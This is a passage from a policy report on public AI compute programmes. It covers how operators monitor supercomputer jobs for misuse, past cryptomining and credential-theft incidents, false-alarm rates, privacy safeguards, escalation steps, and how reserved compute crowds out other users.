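The group appeals on two grounds. It argues first that American policy does not bind a British programme. This is true, but the programme had published the same category in its own rules. The group also argues that existing public models can already do this work. That could have changed the decision, since a refusal achieves little if the capability is freely available. However, the group's application had promised far better designs than any existing model produces, and the group offers no test results to support its new claim. The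 appeal fails, but the reviewer invites the group to apply again with a model that predicts how well current vaccines protect against variants already in circulation, which would help vaccine makers without designing new variants.

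## Monitoring what runs on the machines

An applicant can describe a harmless project and then run something else. The operator can detect this only from the machine's records. Computing centres already collect many records, mostly to keep expensive hardware busy and to show funders how researchers use it. Usage monitoring means also examining these records for signs of misuse.

### What an operator can see

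| Layer | What the operator collects | What it reveals about purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting records | User, project, number of GPUs, start and end times | The size and timing of the work |
| Job scripts and software names | Commands, program names, loaded software | Often the field of research |
| Hardware measurements | Processor and memory use, power, network traffic | The kind of computation |
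| Stored files | Code, data, model weights, results | The most, if an expert reads them |

The scheduling program produces accounting records for charging jobs to projects. A record might show that a job ran on eight GPUs for 25 hours, but it would look the same for a study of protein folding and for a model that writes malware.

Software names are more informative but often misleading, for three reasons given in *SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025). Users can give a program any name, and many leave it as "a.out", the compiler default. A list of loaded software is unreliable because the system loads some packages automatically and researchers copy old job scripts. For a Python program, the name identifies only the Python interpreter, which thousands of unrelated programs share. Most AI research runs in Python, so this last problem affects AI programmes more than most.

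SIREN identifies software by its contents. It calculates a fuzzy hash of each program, a short code that changes only slightly when the program changes slightly. Staff can then score how similar an unknown program is to known ones, from 0 to 100, without reading any of them. For Python jobs, SIREN lists the imported packages and hashes the script. Twelve volunteers tested SIREN on LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, over three months and 13,448 jobs. One program had an uninformative name and path, but its hashes matched a copy of the climate model ICON perfectly, and the software libraries it used also pointed to climate research.

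An earlier project, *Using Malware Detection Techniques* (2024), trained a classifier on fuzzy hashes of 5,333 programs in 92 classes. The classifier scored 90% on a measure that penalizes both missed programs and wrong labels. Hashing works well for scientific packages that many groups share, but is less useful for a new script written by one AI group, because there may be nothing similar to compare it with.

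Hardware measurements don't depend on names, and later parts of this section cover what they can reveal. Stored files reveal the most. A virologist could tell from a team's code and training data that it was building a model to design viruses. But few computing centres employ virologists, and this kind of check requires reading private, unpublished work.

### Tools built for efficiency

The best-known monitoring tool at American academic centres is XDMoD. NSF funded the University at Buffalo to develop it from 2010, because NSF's supercomputers were almost always oversubscribed and managers had no good way to check that they were running well. XDMoD combines accounting records with measurements from inside each job. *Analysis of XDMoD/SUPReMM Data Using Machine Learning Techniques*, by Gallo, White and colleagues, describes one of the tools that supply these measurements, which records processor,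 memory, storage and network activity at the start and end of a job and every ten minutes in between. XDMoD also runs small test programs regularly so that staff can find faulty hardware before users complain.

Managers can break down usage by institution, lead researcher or field of science. However, the field comes from the allocation record, so a figure of 5% of hours for AI safety would be based only on how applicants had described their projects.

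Coverage has also been uneven. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (2018) used detailed job measurements from eight machines, but three others in service at the time did not yet collect them. On Blue Waters, a large NSF-funded machine in Illinois, support staff could look up the performance of any job, according to *Workload Analysis of Blue Waters* (2017).

German centres built similar systems. *MPCDF HPC Performance Monitoring System* (2019) reports that the Max Planck Society's computing centre monitors every job on two machines with about 4,200 nodes in total. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich has shown users live measurements of their own jobs since September 2020. *Operational Data Analytics in Practice* (2021) describes the aim as finding bottlenecks and inefficient jobs.

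These tools measure what their designers wanted to know. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and Austin, 2025) found that moving data in and out of memory, rather than calculation, limited the speed of 81% of jobs. More than half of the jobs that requested GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory never used more than half of it. These findings are valuable to someone buying the next machine, but they don't help distinguish a vaccine project from a weapons project.

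### How well software can classify jobs

Gallo and colleagues tested whether they could identify which program a job was running from its measurements. They used 1.68 million jobs from 2014 on Stampede, a supercomputer in Texas. The records identified the program for 58% of jobs. Another 14% had names that matched no known program, and 28% had no software information.

The team trained a classifier on 100,000 identified jobs from 20 common scientific programs and tested it on another 100,000. It named the right program 97% of the time. It could make a reasonably confident guess for at most about 20% of the unidentified jobs, probably because most ran code users had written themselves. When the team sorted programs into broad groups instead, the classifier recognised 98% of quantum chemistry jobs in the largest group but only 66% of Python jobs. So it was weakest on unfamiliar programs, which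 an operator would most want to identify.

In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran and labelled 3,430 jobs that trained neural networks of 26 types, then tried to identify each job's type from one minute of GPU measurements. The best method was right 93% of the time with data from the middle of a job. With data from the first minute, the best result was 83%, perhaps because most jobs begin by loading data in much the same way. An operator should therefore not judge a job by its first minute. Every test job belonged to one of the 26 types, so the results do not show how the methods would perform on a new design.

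Two studies from 2026 examined the simpler question of whether a GPU is training a model. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine measurements that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They took readings once a second in about 1,400 runs on nine types of GPU. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, without access to the users' code, data or model weights. It recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work as training.

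In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured electrical activity with a probe, which works without the operator's cooperation. From 930 five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen before. The method would suit an outside inspector better than a public programme that runs its own machine, which has little need for a separate probe.

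### Why purpose is harder to recognise than training

Training leaves a physical trace because it involves more work than inference. During inference, a model passes the input forward through its layers. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so processing the same text takes about three times as much computation in training as in inference. The program then updates the weights, and Gargiulo and Kulp found that this step made training particularly easy to recognise.

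*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference could become harder to distinguish as models do more computation while answering and developers find more powerful ways to adapt finished models. Reinforcement learning already combines the two, since the model generates many answers between updates.

Safety research and capability research have no comparable physical difference. Suppose two teams train the same model on 64 GPUs for ten days. One team rewards the model for admitting uncertainty, and the other for winning sales. Both jobs run the same kinds of calculation, use about the same memory and draw about the same power. They differ in which answers earn a reward, and hardware measurements don't include that. Urbina's team made a similar change to turn a program that avoided toxic molecules into one that designed them.

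Reading the code would help, but it might not be enough either. The critic model in the earlier eligibility example could help people find security flaws or help train a better coding model, and its code would be the same in both cases. The difference is in how the team later uses the critic, possibly on another machine or after the award has ended.

Researchers have proposed ways for users to prove facts about a job without revealing everything about it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests confidential computing, in which secure hardware protects code and data and certifies specific properties of the work. A team might one day use this to prove that it trained on an approved dataset. Such proof would be good evidence that the team met a condition such as "no virus sequences", but it would not show that the project was safety research.

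### Insiders who mined cryptocurrency

The best-documented misuse of public supercomputers is cryptocurrency mining, not dangerous research. Miners earn digital coins by doing huge numbers of calculations.

*OIG Semiannual Report March 2014* (2014), from NSF's Office of Inspector General (OIG), describes a researcher who mined bitcoin on NSF-funded supercomputers at two universities. He used over $150,000 worth of computing to produce coins worth $8,000 to $10,000 at the time. Investigators learned about the mining from reports they received. The researcher said he had been testing the computers, but neither university had authorised any tests. He lost access to every NSF-funded supercomputer, and NSF suspended him across the federal government. The coins later rose so much in value that an auction returned almost $820,000 to NSF, according to NSF OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2018).

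CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, called the police after noticing that something was seriously impairing its systems. A contractor hired in January 2018 to archive data and support software had used its supercomputers to mine about A$9,400 in cryptocurrency, costing the agency at least A$76,000. He received a 15-month sentence to serve in the community, including 300 hours of unpaid work, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020).

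Both men had legitimate access, so identity checks would not have stopped them. Mining is easier to detect than most misuse because it repeats a few well-known calculations. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues, 2019) showed that these calculations leave recognisable patterns in a processor's built-in counters. A university described in *Crypto-Hotwire* (2021) watches for network traffic to known mining servers, unusual machine behaviour, and warnings from other institutions. Its staff inspect a suspect machine before drawing conclusions.

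The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing bans cryptocurrency mining on its machines except for research that its director has approved. A programme could start its automated monitoring with mining, because it is common, costly and fairly easy to recognise.

### The 2020 intrusions

In May 2020 attackers broke into supercomputers in Britain, Germany and Switzerland. *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reports nearly a dozen affected centres. The attackers had stolen researchers' credentials for SSH, the system most supercomputer users log in with. SSH lets a user log in with a digital key stored in a file instead of typing a password. Researchers often have accounts on several machines, so a key stolen at one site could let attackers into another.

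Staff at ARCHER, then Britain's national supercomputer in Edinburgh, learned of the attack from their supplier, Cray, part of Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Cray recognised traces of an attack that another site had warned it about, according to Simpson, Whiting and colleagues (2020), in *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report*. Davenport (2026), in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, traces the warning from the Jülich centre in Germany to Cray's German staff, then to its British staff and to ARCHER.

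Davenport led the response at the University of Bath, which had a smaller machine with 400 users. An email about ARCHER reached the university's team late on Monday 11 May. By Tuesday afternoon staff knew that one account on the affected machines also had access to theirs, and that evening they blocked outgoing connections. On Wednesday they discovered that the university's filter had been sending the incident emails to spam. They took the machine offline that afternoon and brought it back nine days later.

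Accounts of the attack still differ. Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks* quotes a European research security team that blamed cryptocurrency mining, and a security firm that named the software flaw it thought the attackers had used. Davenport suspects the mining may have been camouflage, and says universities still don't know how the attackers gained full control of the machines.

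ARCHER was offline for ten days after the attack, and the University of Duisburg-Essen did not resume even restricted service until September. ARCHER's staff reset every password and key, restored files to their state before the attack and added monitoring for malicious activity. From then on, users had to log in with both a key and a password. Routine account requests rose from 226 in April to 2,476 in May, mainly because of the resets. ARCHER also began asking users to confirm their details every year, which helps staff find and close unused accounts.

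Some British research software engineers wondered whether a second login step was excessive. HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) record concerns that it would disrupt automated work that connects to a machine many times a day, though American centres already used it widely. A centre can reduce the problem by running that work inside its own secure network.

These intrusions matter for a programme worried about dangerous research because a thief with a stolen account inherits its owner's clearance. The account belongs to a vetted person on an approved project, so only its behaviour can reveal the theft. The NSF, CSIRO and ARCHER intrusions were discovered through reports, a slow system and a supplier's warning, according to published descriptions, none of which mentions software that classifies jobs. A programme should therefore have a phone number that other centres can call at any hour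 and a plan for responding, which Bath lacked for its supercomputer.

### Why most alerts would be false

Suppose users run 100,000 jobs in a year and 10 of them are prohibited. A monitoring program flags 90% of the prohibited jobs and 1% of the others.

- It flags 9 of the 10 prohibited jobs.
- It also flags 1% of the 99,990 permitted jobs, or about 1,000.
- Staff receive about 1,009 alerts, of which 9 are real. That is one in 112.

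The program is quite accurate, but prohibited jobs are so rare that false alarms greatly outnumber them. For half of the alerts to be real, the program could raise a false alarm on only about one in 11,000 permitted jobs. Published accuracy figures can hide this problem. In Rahman and Tajdari's study, more than 60% of the runs were training, so a false-alarm rate of 3.1% had little effect on the overall result. At that rate, these 100,000 jobs would produce about 3,100 false alarms.

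If the program suspended accounts automatically, it would interrupt around a thousand permitted jobs to stop nine prohibited ones. Staff should therefore use alerts only to decide where to look first. Suppose an official spends five minutes comparing each flagged job with its project's plan, and clears 95% of the false alarms and, by mistake, one real case. About 50 false alarms and 8 real cases remain, so about one in seven is real. If specialists then spent two hours on each, the two stages together would take about 200 hours a year.

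Staff can save time by reviewing each project's alerts together, because a team that runs 400 similar jobs may trigger 400 alerts for the same innocent reason. Reviewers should also record why they cleared each alert, so that the programme can correct rules that keep flagging legitimate work.

The monitoring program can miss a prohibited job. In the example, one is among the nearly 99,000 jobs that the program did not flag. If staff checked 1,000 of those at random, they would have about a 1% chance of finding it.

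### Checking an award against its purpose

Monitoring can show that a project isn't following its plan. For example, the group that received 9,000 GPU-hours to train several hundred small models that cheat should have accounting records of hundreds of short jobs on a few GPUs each. If the records instead show one job on 256 GPUs for 35 hours, which uses almost the whole award, the group has clearly done something else.

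The reason may be innocent: the group may have learned nothing from its first small models and decided to study a larger one. Strictly enforcing a limit on permitted purposes, like the one at Isambard-AI, will punish researchers for learning from their results. A programme should let teams change their plans with a short message, and refer the change to the screening officials only if it alters an answer on the hazard questionnaire.

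A match between the records and the plan is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because several hundred short jobs could either train models that cheat or tune a commercial product. To confirm the purpose, someone has to see what the jobs produced.

Spot checks would be a practical way to monitor what projects run. Staff pick two jobs from a project's accounting records, and the team spends half an hour showing a specialist the code, settings and results. Because staff choose the jobs, the team can't prepare only its best examples. If each check took two hours of staff time, checking all 72 projects in the earlier estimate for a safety reserve would take 144 hours a year. The checks would also help researchers who had lost hours to badly written code. However, a team could show genuine safety results and later use the same model for something else.

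### Privacy and unpublished work

Usage records show when someone works, whom they work with and how often their experiments fail. A job name or a list of packages could also reveal an unpublished idea to a rival.

To protect privacy, the MIT team removed or anonymised identifying data, and SIREN collected data only from users who had chosen to load it. But anonymity is hard to guarantee in a small group. One of SIREN's twelve users ran 88% of all jobs, so a colleague might easily guess who it was. Voluntary collection suits research better than enforcement, because someone misusing the machine is unlikely to volunteer.

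Isambard-AI's terms give its operator, the University of Bristol, wide access to information. Users must provide details about their data and results when the university reasonably asks for them to check compliance. The university may share details of a project or its materials with UKRI, whether or not UKRI requires it, and with other government or judicial authorities when they require it. The terms do not commit the university to telling the user. This could worry a company with trade secrets or a safety team that has found a serious flaw in a widely used model.

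A programme could keep these powers and still limit how staff use them:

- Routine monitoring covers accounting records and hardware measurements. Staff open private files only with a written reason and a second official's approval.
- Anyone who examines a project's unpublished work signs a confidentiality agreement and must not be competing for the same hours. This rules out many of the applicants who serve as reviewers in Britain's open calls.
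- The programme deletes detailed measurements a year after the award ends, unless an investigation is still open. It keeps the accounting totals for longer.
- Users learn what the programme collects before they accept an award, and hear afterwards if staff have opened their files, unless telling them would endanger an investigation.

### From a query to suspension

Bristol's powers to suspend users and end their access already allow a graduated response. The centre deals with minor breaches itself and may inform the project's lead researcher or the agency that made the award. Repeated minor breaches or a single serious one can lead to suspension. Ending access requires stronger grounds: the university must reasonably conclude that a serious breach occurred, or that the user's activity threatens the system, its other users or someone outside it.

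A programme could make the steps more predictable by publishing them.

| Step | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Query | A job doesn't fit the plan | Staff ask the lead researcher to explain within five working days, and jobs continue |
| Correction | The mismatch is real but harmless | The team updates its plan or returns the hours |
| Hold | The team doesn't answer, or the work may be hazardous | Staff block new jobs while a specialist reviews the project within five working days |
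| Suspension | There is strong evidence of serious misuse | Staff stop all jobs, close the accounts and give written reasons |
| Termination | An investigation confirms serious misuse | The project loses its award, and staff report any crime to the police |

Most alerts should end with the first step. Staff should skip to suspension if they suspect a stolen account or see an attack on someone else's system, because waiting five days could let the harm spread. They should phone the account's owner straight away, using a number already on file, since a thief may be reading the owner's email.

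Stopping a job can also destroy work. Isambard-AI keeps no backups of users' data, so staff should save a copy of the project's files and logs before they change anything. The copy preserves evidence of any wrongdoing and lets a team that did nothing wrong resume quickly. If an alert is false, the programme should return any GPU-hours the team lost and extend the project's deadline by the length of the interruption.

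## Preventing the crowding-out of other users and other spending

On a busy machine, GPU-hours given to a safety project are unavailable to other users. The term "crowding-out" covers four different effects. Large projects can displace small ones. Topics that the government favours can displace research that scientists chose. AI can displace the simulations for which governments built most supercomputers. Free public compute can also displace money that universities, firms or AI companies would otherwise have spent. Each effect needs its own evidence and remedy, because a rule that protects small projects will not stop a firm from replacing its paid cloud contract with free public compute.

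### Large projects and small ones

The supercomputer centres that NSF opened in the 1980s have the fullest record. *Report of the Task Force on the Future of the NSF Supercomputer* (Bement, Kollman and colleagues, 1995), a review of the centres for NSF's director, found that about 8% of users had consumed about 80% of the computing time over five years. In 1994, 332 people used 64% of that year's time. Researchers requested at least twice as much time as the centres had, and the unmet share was growing.

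Usage this concentrated doesn't prove that large users displaced small ones. A student who needs ten hours and gets them loses nothing when somebody else gets a million. The number of users fell from 8,580 in 1992 to 7,426 in 1994, while total usage rose more than fivefold. But Bement and colleagues attributed part of the fall to a deliberate policy of helping small users move to workstations, which could do many of the same calculations nearly as fast for much less money. They thought the national machines should be used mainly for work that smaller machines couldn't do.

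A few projects took most of the time, but the group changed from year to year and newcomers could join it. None of the 24 largest projects of early 1995 had counted as large in 1992, and only six had in 1994. More than two-thirds of the leaders of the top 50 projects had not been in the top 50 three years before. Hart's *Longitudinal user and usage patterns in the XSEDE user community* found a similar pattern at NSF's later system, where large users had some tendency to stay large but the community was much more dynamic than people assumed. *TAS view of XSEDE users and usage* describes a core of users who persisted for many years despite a large yearly turnover.

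Cuts to awards are more direct evidence because they show people getting less than they asked for. At one of XSEDE's June meetings, 138 projects shared 341 million of the 924 million hours requested, or 37%, according to ADMIN Magazine's *XSEDE Gives Out $17 Million in Supercomputer Time*. Canada's programme met 24% of the demand for GPUs in 2022, after requests had more than tripled in five years. When it divides GPUs, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada considers a research group's size and previous GPU use as well as its score. Size and previous use both favour established teams.

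Small users in Canada mostly don't have to compete for compute awards. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada sets a minimum size for competitive awards, partly to limit the number of applications it must review. Anyone with an account can run smaller jobs on free capacity, at lower priority and with no guaranteed amount. Many groups still use at least as much compute this way as the smallest competitive award provides. This suggests that many small users are not being crowded out, although a group with a conference deadline would find it hard to rely on this capacity.

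Britain has openly chosen to favour large projects. One principle in the UK government's compute roadmap is "Inclusivity, but not equality", which means that anyone may apply to AIRR, but the programme will not spread its capacity thinly. Another is "Big bets over small wins". The government complained that the old system rewarded keeping machines full rather than producing important results. That may be right, but one award of 1.4 million GPU-hours uses as much of Isambard-AI as 140 full Gateway awards. A programme can judge whether that exchange is worthwhile only if it records what the smaller applicants would have done.

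### Favoured topics and researchers' own choices

AIRR is now a test of whether priority topics displace others. In November 2026 the government published an evaluation of AIRR's first phase by the consultancy London Economics. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the consultants found enough capacity to meet demand during the period they studied. If so, no topic could have displaced another by much. But the consultants also noticed that, as the Sovereign AI Unit's start-ups receive their hours, demand indicators are "starting to already appear constrained by system capacity".

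The start-ups' awards are large enough to explain this. The University of Bristol named six companies that would receive compute from the unit's first round, besides one in which it was investing. If each used the full million GPU-hours on offer, together they would use 6 million, which is 13% of Isambard-AI's yearly maximum and three-quarters of the hours in the Open Access call. Their work ranges from research on diseases such as Alzheimer's to a coding assistant and AI-generated content for the internet.

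In June 2026 Sovereign AI announced that it was doubling the compute for its start-ups. Isambard-AI had about 5,448 GPUs in July 2025, according to a government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, and it has the same number today. Any extra hours on that machine must come from idle time or from other users. Some may come instead from Zenith, which is more powerful than the Cambridge machine it replaced. Neither announcement gives the total size of the start-ups' share, so outsiders can see that capacity is tightening but not how much of this is due to the start-up track.

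The *AI open access call* also lets officials pause a project after it has started, to make way for urgent national needs or any other project the government considers high-priority. The call sets no limit on the length of a pause, and it provides for help with rescheduling but not for an extension of the award.

Suppose a six-month project plans to use 1.4 million GPU-hours at a steady rate on 320 GPUs, but officials pause it for the first 30 days. To finish on time, it would need about 384 GPUs for the remaining five months, which its usage quota might not allow. A fair version of the clause would require officials to extend the award by the length of the pause, relax the quota and publish how many hours each pause took from other users.

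There is little evidence of how giving priority to urgent research in past emergencies affected everyone else. The Covid-19 consortium had no shared accounting system, so nobody can say which projects waited while its members gave computing time to pandemic research.

The evidence is better on whether researchers will change topic to follow resources. Kyle Myers studied targeted funding calls at the US National Institutes of Health and reported in 2020 that it takes a lot of money to get scientists to move even slightly away from their usual subject. He also found that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the cost. If researchers respond to free computing time in the same way, a safety reserve will mainly support people who already do related work. Other subjects would lose computing hours, but few of their scientists would switch to safety research.

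### AI and simulation

AI has become a larger part of what national systems do. ACCESS (2026) reports that AI-related project activity grew by 900% between September 2022 and June 2026. Over the same period, ACCESS came to support twice as many projects as XSEDE had. These figures count activity and projects rather than computing hours, so they don't show whether climate modellers or chemists got less time.

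A programme that wants to know whether AI is harming simulation should look at hours and waiting times, because a falling share of usage may only mean that the machine has grown. This happened at the NSF centres in the early 1990s, when they moved from vector machines, which apply one operation to long lists of numbers, to parallel machines with many processors. Some scientists feared for programs that ran well only on vector machines. According to Bement and colleagues, parallel machines went from 20% of usage in 1992 to an estimated 80% in 1995. Total usage grew about tenfold in those years, from 399,000 standard units to an estimated 4.1 million, so vector usage still rose from about 320,000 units to an estimated 820,000.

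The choice of chips can also disadvantage simulation users. Many physical simulations need 64-bit numbers to keep small errors from building up, whereas AI models work well with 16 bits or fewer, and chipmakers increasingly design for AI. Nvidia's H100 can perform up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, but its later B300 can perform little more than one trillion. A centre that replaced H100s with B300s could give simulation users the same number of GPU-hours and still leave them much worse off.

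Britain plans to keep AI and traditional simulation largely apart. Its July 2025 roadmap promised over £1 billion to expand AIRR and up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh, due in 2027, that will serve both uses. Separate machines keep AI users out of the simulation queue, but the machines still depend on the same budget. Salmon describes long arguments between the current government and its predecessor over whether anyone had allocated money for Edinburgh. The roadmap also warned that most of the country's public research systems would reach the end of their lives within 18 months. If the replacement is late, simulation researchers could lose capacity even if AI projects take none of their hours.

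Which users lose computing time to a safety reserve depends on the machine. On Isambard-AI, the reserve would mostly displace other AI research, including AI for medicine and materials. On Frontier, which is used heavily for scientific simulation, the same reserve would take time from physicists and climate scientists. A programme with a choice of machines should put safety research on the one built for AI.

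### Free compute and other people's money

Free computing time can change what researchers buy. Critics of the NSF centres worried that a researcher would use free supercomputer hours when a cheap workstation or another graduate student would have done more good. NSF officials were also tempted to favour supercomputer hours, because the hours came out of another part of the budget. Others feared that if every group had cash instead of hours, each would make a sensible small purchase, and nobody would pool enough money for a machine that could solve the hardest problems.

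Bement and colleagues sided mostly with the second group. They found "little evidence" that free computer time was distorting decisions, and noted that almost every user of the centres also had powerful workstations. That is limited support, since a researcher who owns one workstation might have bought three if the centres had charged. There were also signs that public money attracted other money. States, universities, companies and other agencies contributed about as much as NSF's core funding, though a good part of that was discounts and equipment from computer makers. Sales of time to industry fell in 1991 because three firms stopped buying it. Each then bought its own high-performance machine, which is the opposite of what the displacement theory predicts, though three firms are too few to establish a pattern.

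Economists have studied the wider question of whether public research money replaces private money, with mixed results. In 2000, Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed 33 sets of findings, 11 of which suggested that it does. Replacement appeared more often in studies of individual firms (9 of 19) than in those of whole industries or countries (2 of 14). Studies of single firms would miss any gains that spread to other firms.

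Later studies of small firms have had mixed results. Scott Wallsten concluded in 2000 that grants under an American scheme for small businesses had replaced the firms' own research spending dollar for dollar. Sabrina Howell compared firms that narrowly won Energy Department grants under the same scheme with firms that narrowly missed them. She reported in 2017 that an early-stage grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from about 10% to 19%. The results may differ because of which firms received the money. A young company that cannot yet raise funds has little spending of its own for a grant to replace.

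Universities show less sign of displacement. Lauren Lanahan, Alexandra Graddy-Reed and Maryann Feldman estimated in 2016 that a 1% rise in federal funding for a university field was associated with rises of 0.47% in funding from industry, 0.41% from non-profits and 0.22% from state and local government. Across rich countries, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to 5% to 6% more privately funded research.

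None of these studies measured free GPU-hours, and compute may affect spending differently from a grant. A firm can't pay salaries with an allocation, but if it was already renting GPUs, the award replaces that bill and leaves the firm with spare cash. So displacement is most likely among companies with large cloud accounts and least likely among academics with small budgets. *TAS view of XSEDE users and usage* found two groups of researchers, one with a lot of outside funding relative to its free computing time and one with very little. The second group had little outside money that free computing could save.

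AIRR could replace some of what British firms already spend on compute. Salmon describes a survey by the consultancy Technopolis in which almost half of users relied on local or private clusters, and industry used commercial clouds heavily. The start-ups that applied to Sovereign AI requested an average of about 335,000 GPU-hours each, worth about $1 million at $3 an hour. Few young companies would have bought that much, so most of this demand probably exists only because the hours are free. But some of these firms would have bought part of it, and the programme could find out which ones by asking for their recent cloud bills.

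Public compute might also lead AI companies to spend less on safety research and leave it to universities. No study appears to have tested this. It is unlikely at present because a reserve of 2 million GPU-hours is worth $6 million, a trivial sum for a company that trains leading models. The risk would be greater if a programme gave hours to the companies for product testing that they ought to pay for themselves.

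### Dependence on a few suppliers

Companies that donate compute may gain future business from it. In 2021 the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two American research organisations, objected that the planned NAIRR would entrench the large technology companies whose power it was supposed to balance. The argument applies especially to cloud credits. A research group writes its software for the donor's cloud, stores its data there and trains its students on the donor's tools. When the credits run out, moving elsewhere takes weeks of work, so the group spends its next public grant with the same company.

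The case for gifts is that they provide machines researchers would otherwise lack, and that the NSF centres' record with them is fairly good. Computer makers were the centres' largest source of support after NSF, giving discounts, software, equipment and staff worth 34% to 57% of NSF's contribution. Bement and colleagues saw no obvious harm from this, partly, they thought, because each of the four centres dealt with a different set of suppliers and none had an exclusive arrangement. The companies also benefited legitimately, by learning what scientists needed from their next machines.

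The centres' only serious failure with a supplier involved a purchase that NSF had encouraged. The John von Neumann Center, one of the original five, had planned its service around a new computer from a young company, ETA. After ETA failed, NSF reviewed the centre and decided not to renew it, and the centre closed. Relying on a single supplier is therefore dangerous even when the supplier has donated nothing.

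The United States and Britain both have plans to spread the risk across suppliers. The NAIRR Task Force wanted a mix of public and commercial providers, chosen through open competitions and paid from a six-year budget of $2.25 billion. It wanted gifts to be a supplement at most, but the pilot that followed relied on them heavily. The UK roadmap promises to use a broad range of suppliers, reserve part of AIRR for new kinds of chips, and make it easy to move work between machines. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* lists AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia as partners.

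Using several chip suppliers also creates work for users. Cambridge's public AI machine used Intel GPUs in 2024 and now uses AMD ones, while Bristol's uses Nvidia's. A team that moves between them has to adapt and retest its code, which is hard for a small safety group without an engineer. Programmes can reduce both problems by accepting credits from several companies, paying staff to help users move, and refusing gifts that require researchers to use one company's software.

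### How a reserve affects the open pool

A safety reserve could leave less compute for other users. Suppose applicants to an open call request 20 million GPU-hours and the programme has 8 million to give, enough to meet 40% of demand. Setting aside 2 million hours for safety research would cut the open pool by a quarter, to 6 million. If requests stayed the same, the pool would meet only 30% of demand.

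The real loss depends on what happens to the safety projects and to any hours they leave unused.

| Scenario | Hours in the open pool | Hours requested | Share met |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 8 million | 20 million | 40% |
| Reserve of 2 million, requests unchanged | 6 million | 20 million | 30% |
| Safety projects take 2 million hours of requests with them | 6 million | 18 million | 33% |
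| Requests unchanged, half the reserve returns unused | 7 million | 20 million | 35% |
| Requests unchanged, programme adds 2 million hours | 8 million | 20 million | 40% |

The third scenario is the most realistic if safety groups were already applying to open calls. Before the reserve, everyone else requested 18 million hours and received 40% of them, or 7.2 million. With the reserve, they receive 6 million. They lose 1.2 million hours rather than 2 million, because the safety projects would have won 800,000 in open competition.

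Under Britain's tier system, the loss would fall mainly on the middle tier, whose projects enter a lottery for the hours the top tier leaves. If top-tier projects in this example request 4 million hours, the middle tier would have 4 million without a reserve and only 2 million with one, while the highest-rated projects would lose nothing. Middle-tier projects are good enough to receive public compute, so the programme should count how many of them miss out.

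### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Works best against | Does little about |
|---|---|---|
| Floor for small projects | Large awards that use up a call | Displacement of whole subjects |
| Cap on each project | One team dominating a machine | Many large awards at once |
| Usage quotas | Long queues when projects rush to finish | The total that each project receives |
| Expiry of unused hours | Idle reserves | Hours wasted on poor work |
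| Co-funding | Subsidies to firms that could pay | Universities, which are exempt in Britain |
| More capacity | Shortages that affect everyone | Favouritism in who gets the new hours |

Guaranteeing small projects a minimum number of hours takes little from large ones. In the hypothetical pool of 6 million hours, suppose small projects account for 2 million of the 20 million hours requested. If the programme meets 30% of every request, small projects get 600,000 hours in total. Guaranteeing them 1 million would meet half of their demand, and the programme could still meet about 28% of the demand from large projects. Applicants might split a large project into small ones to claim the guaranteed hours, so the programme should allow each research group only one small award at a time.

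Some but not all American machines have caps. In an earlier call of its second competition, the Energy Department refused to review any request for more than 25% of a machine's available hours, according to DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap*. On Frontier, the limit was 5.5 million of 22 million node-hours. ACCESS sets no upper limit, though the operators of individual machines may. The largest award in Britain's Open Access call is 17.5% of the hours on offer, which is stricter than the Energy Department's rule. However, any number of teams from one organisation can apply, so a cap for each organisation would limit its combined awards, which a cap for each project does not.

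Limits on how quickly teams can use their hours are fair to others in the queue but can ruin the safety projects that most need public compute. A team with 100,000 GPU-hours for pretraining might want to run 128 GPUs continuously for about 33 days. If a 12-month award released only one-twelfth of its hours each month, the same work would take almost a year. The operator could let such teams book a short burst in advance, when demand is expected to be low, in return for using little during the rest of the award.

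#### Expiry and co-funding

Rules that take back unused hours need careful design. DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information* lists two cuts for the current year. On 1 November 2026, projects that had used less than 10% of their award lost a quarter of their unused balance, and those that had used between 10% and 25% lost 15%. On 1 March 2027, projects that have used less than 25% will lose half of their remaining balance, and those that have used between 25% and 50% will lose a quarter. Project leaders get a reminder two weeks before each cut and can ask for an exemption.

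Fixed steps like these give researchers a reason to waste computing time. With an award of 1 million hours and no cut in November, a team that has used 249,000 hours by March loses 375,500, while a team that has used 251,000 loses about 187,000. Running 2,000 hours of pointless jobs in February would reduce the first team's loss by about 188,000 hours.

NERSC, the Energy Department's computing centre in Berkeley, used a smoother formula in 2024. It compared each project's usage with its own plan for the quarter and took back half of the shortfall. A project that planned to use 2,500 node-hours and used 1,000 lost 750. Because the formula has no threshold, projects gain much less from a last-minute burst of usage, although applicants can protect themselves by planning to use little at the start.

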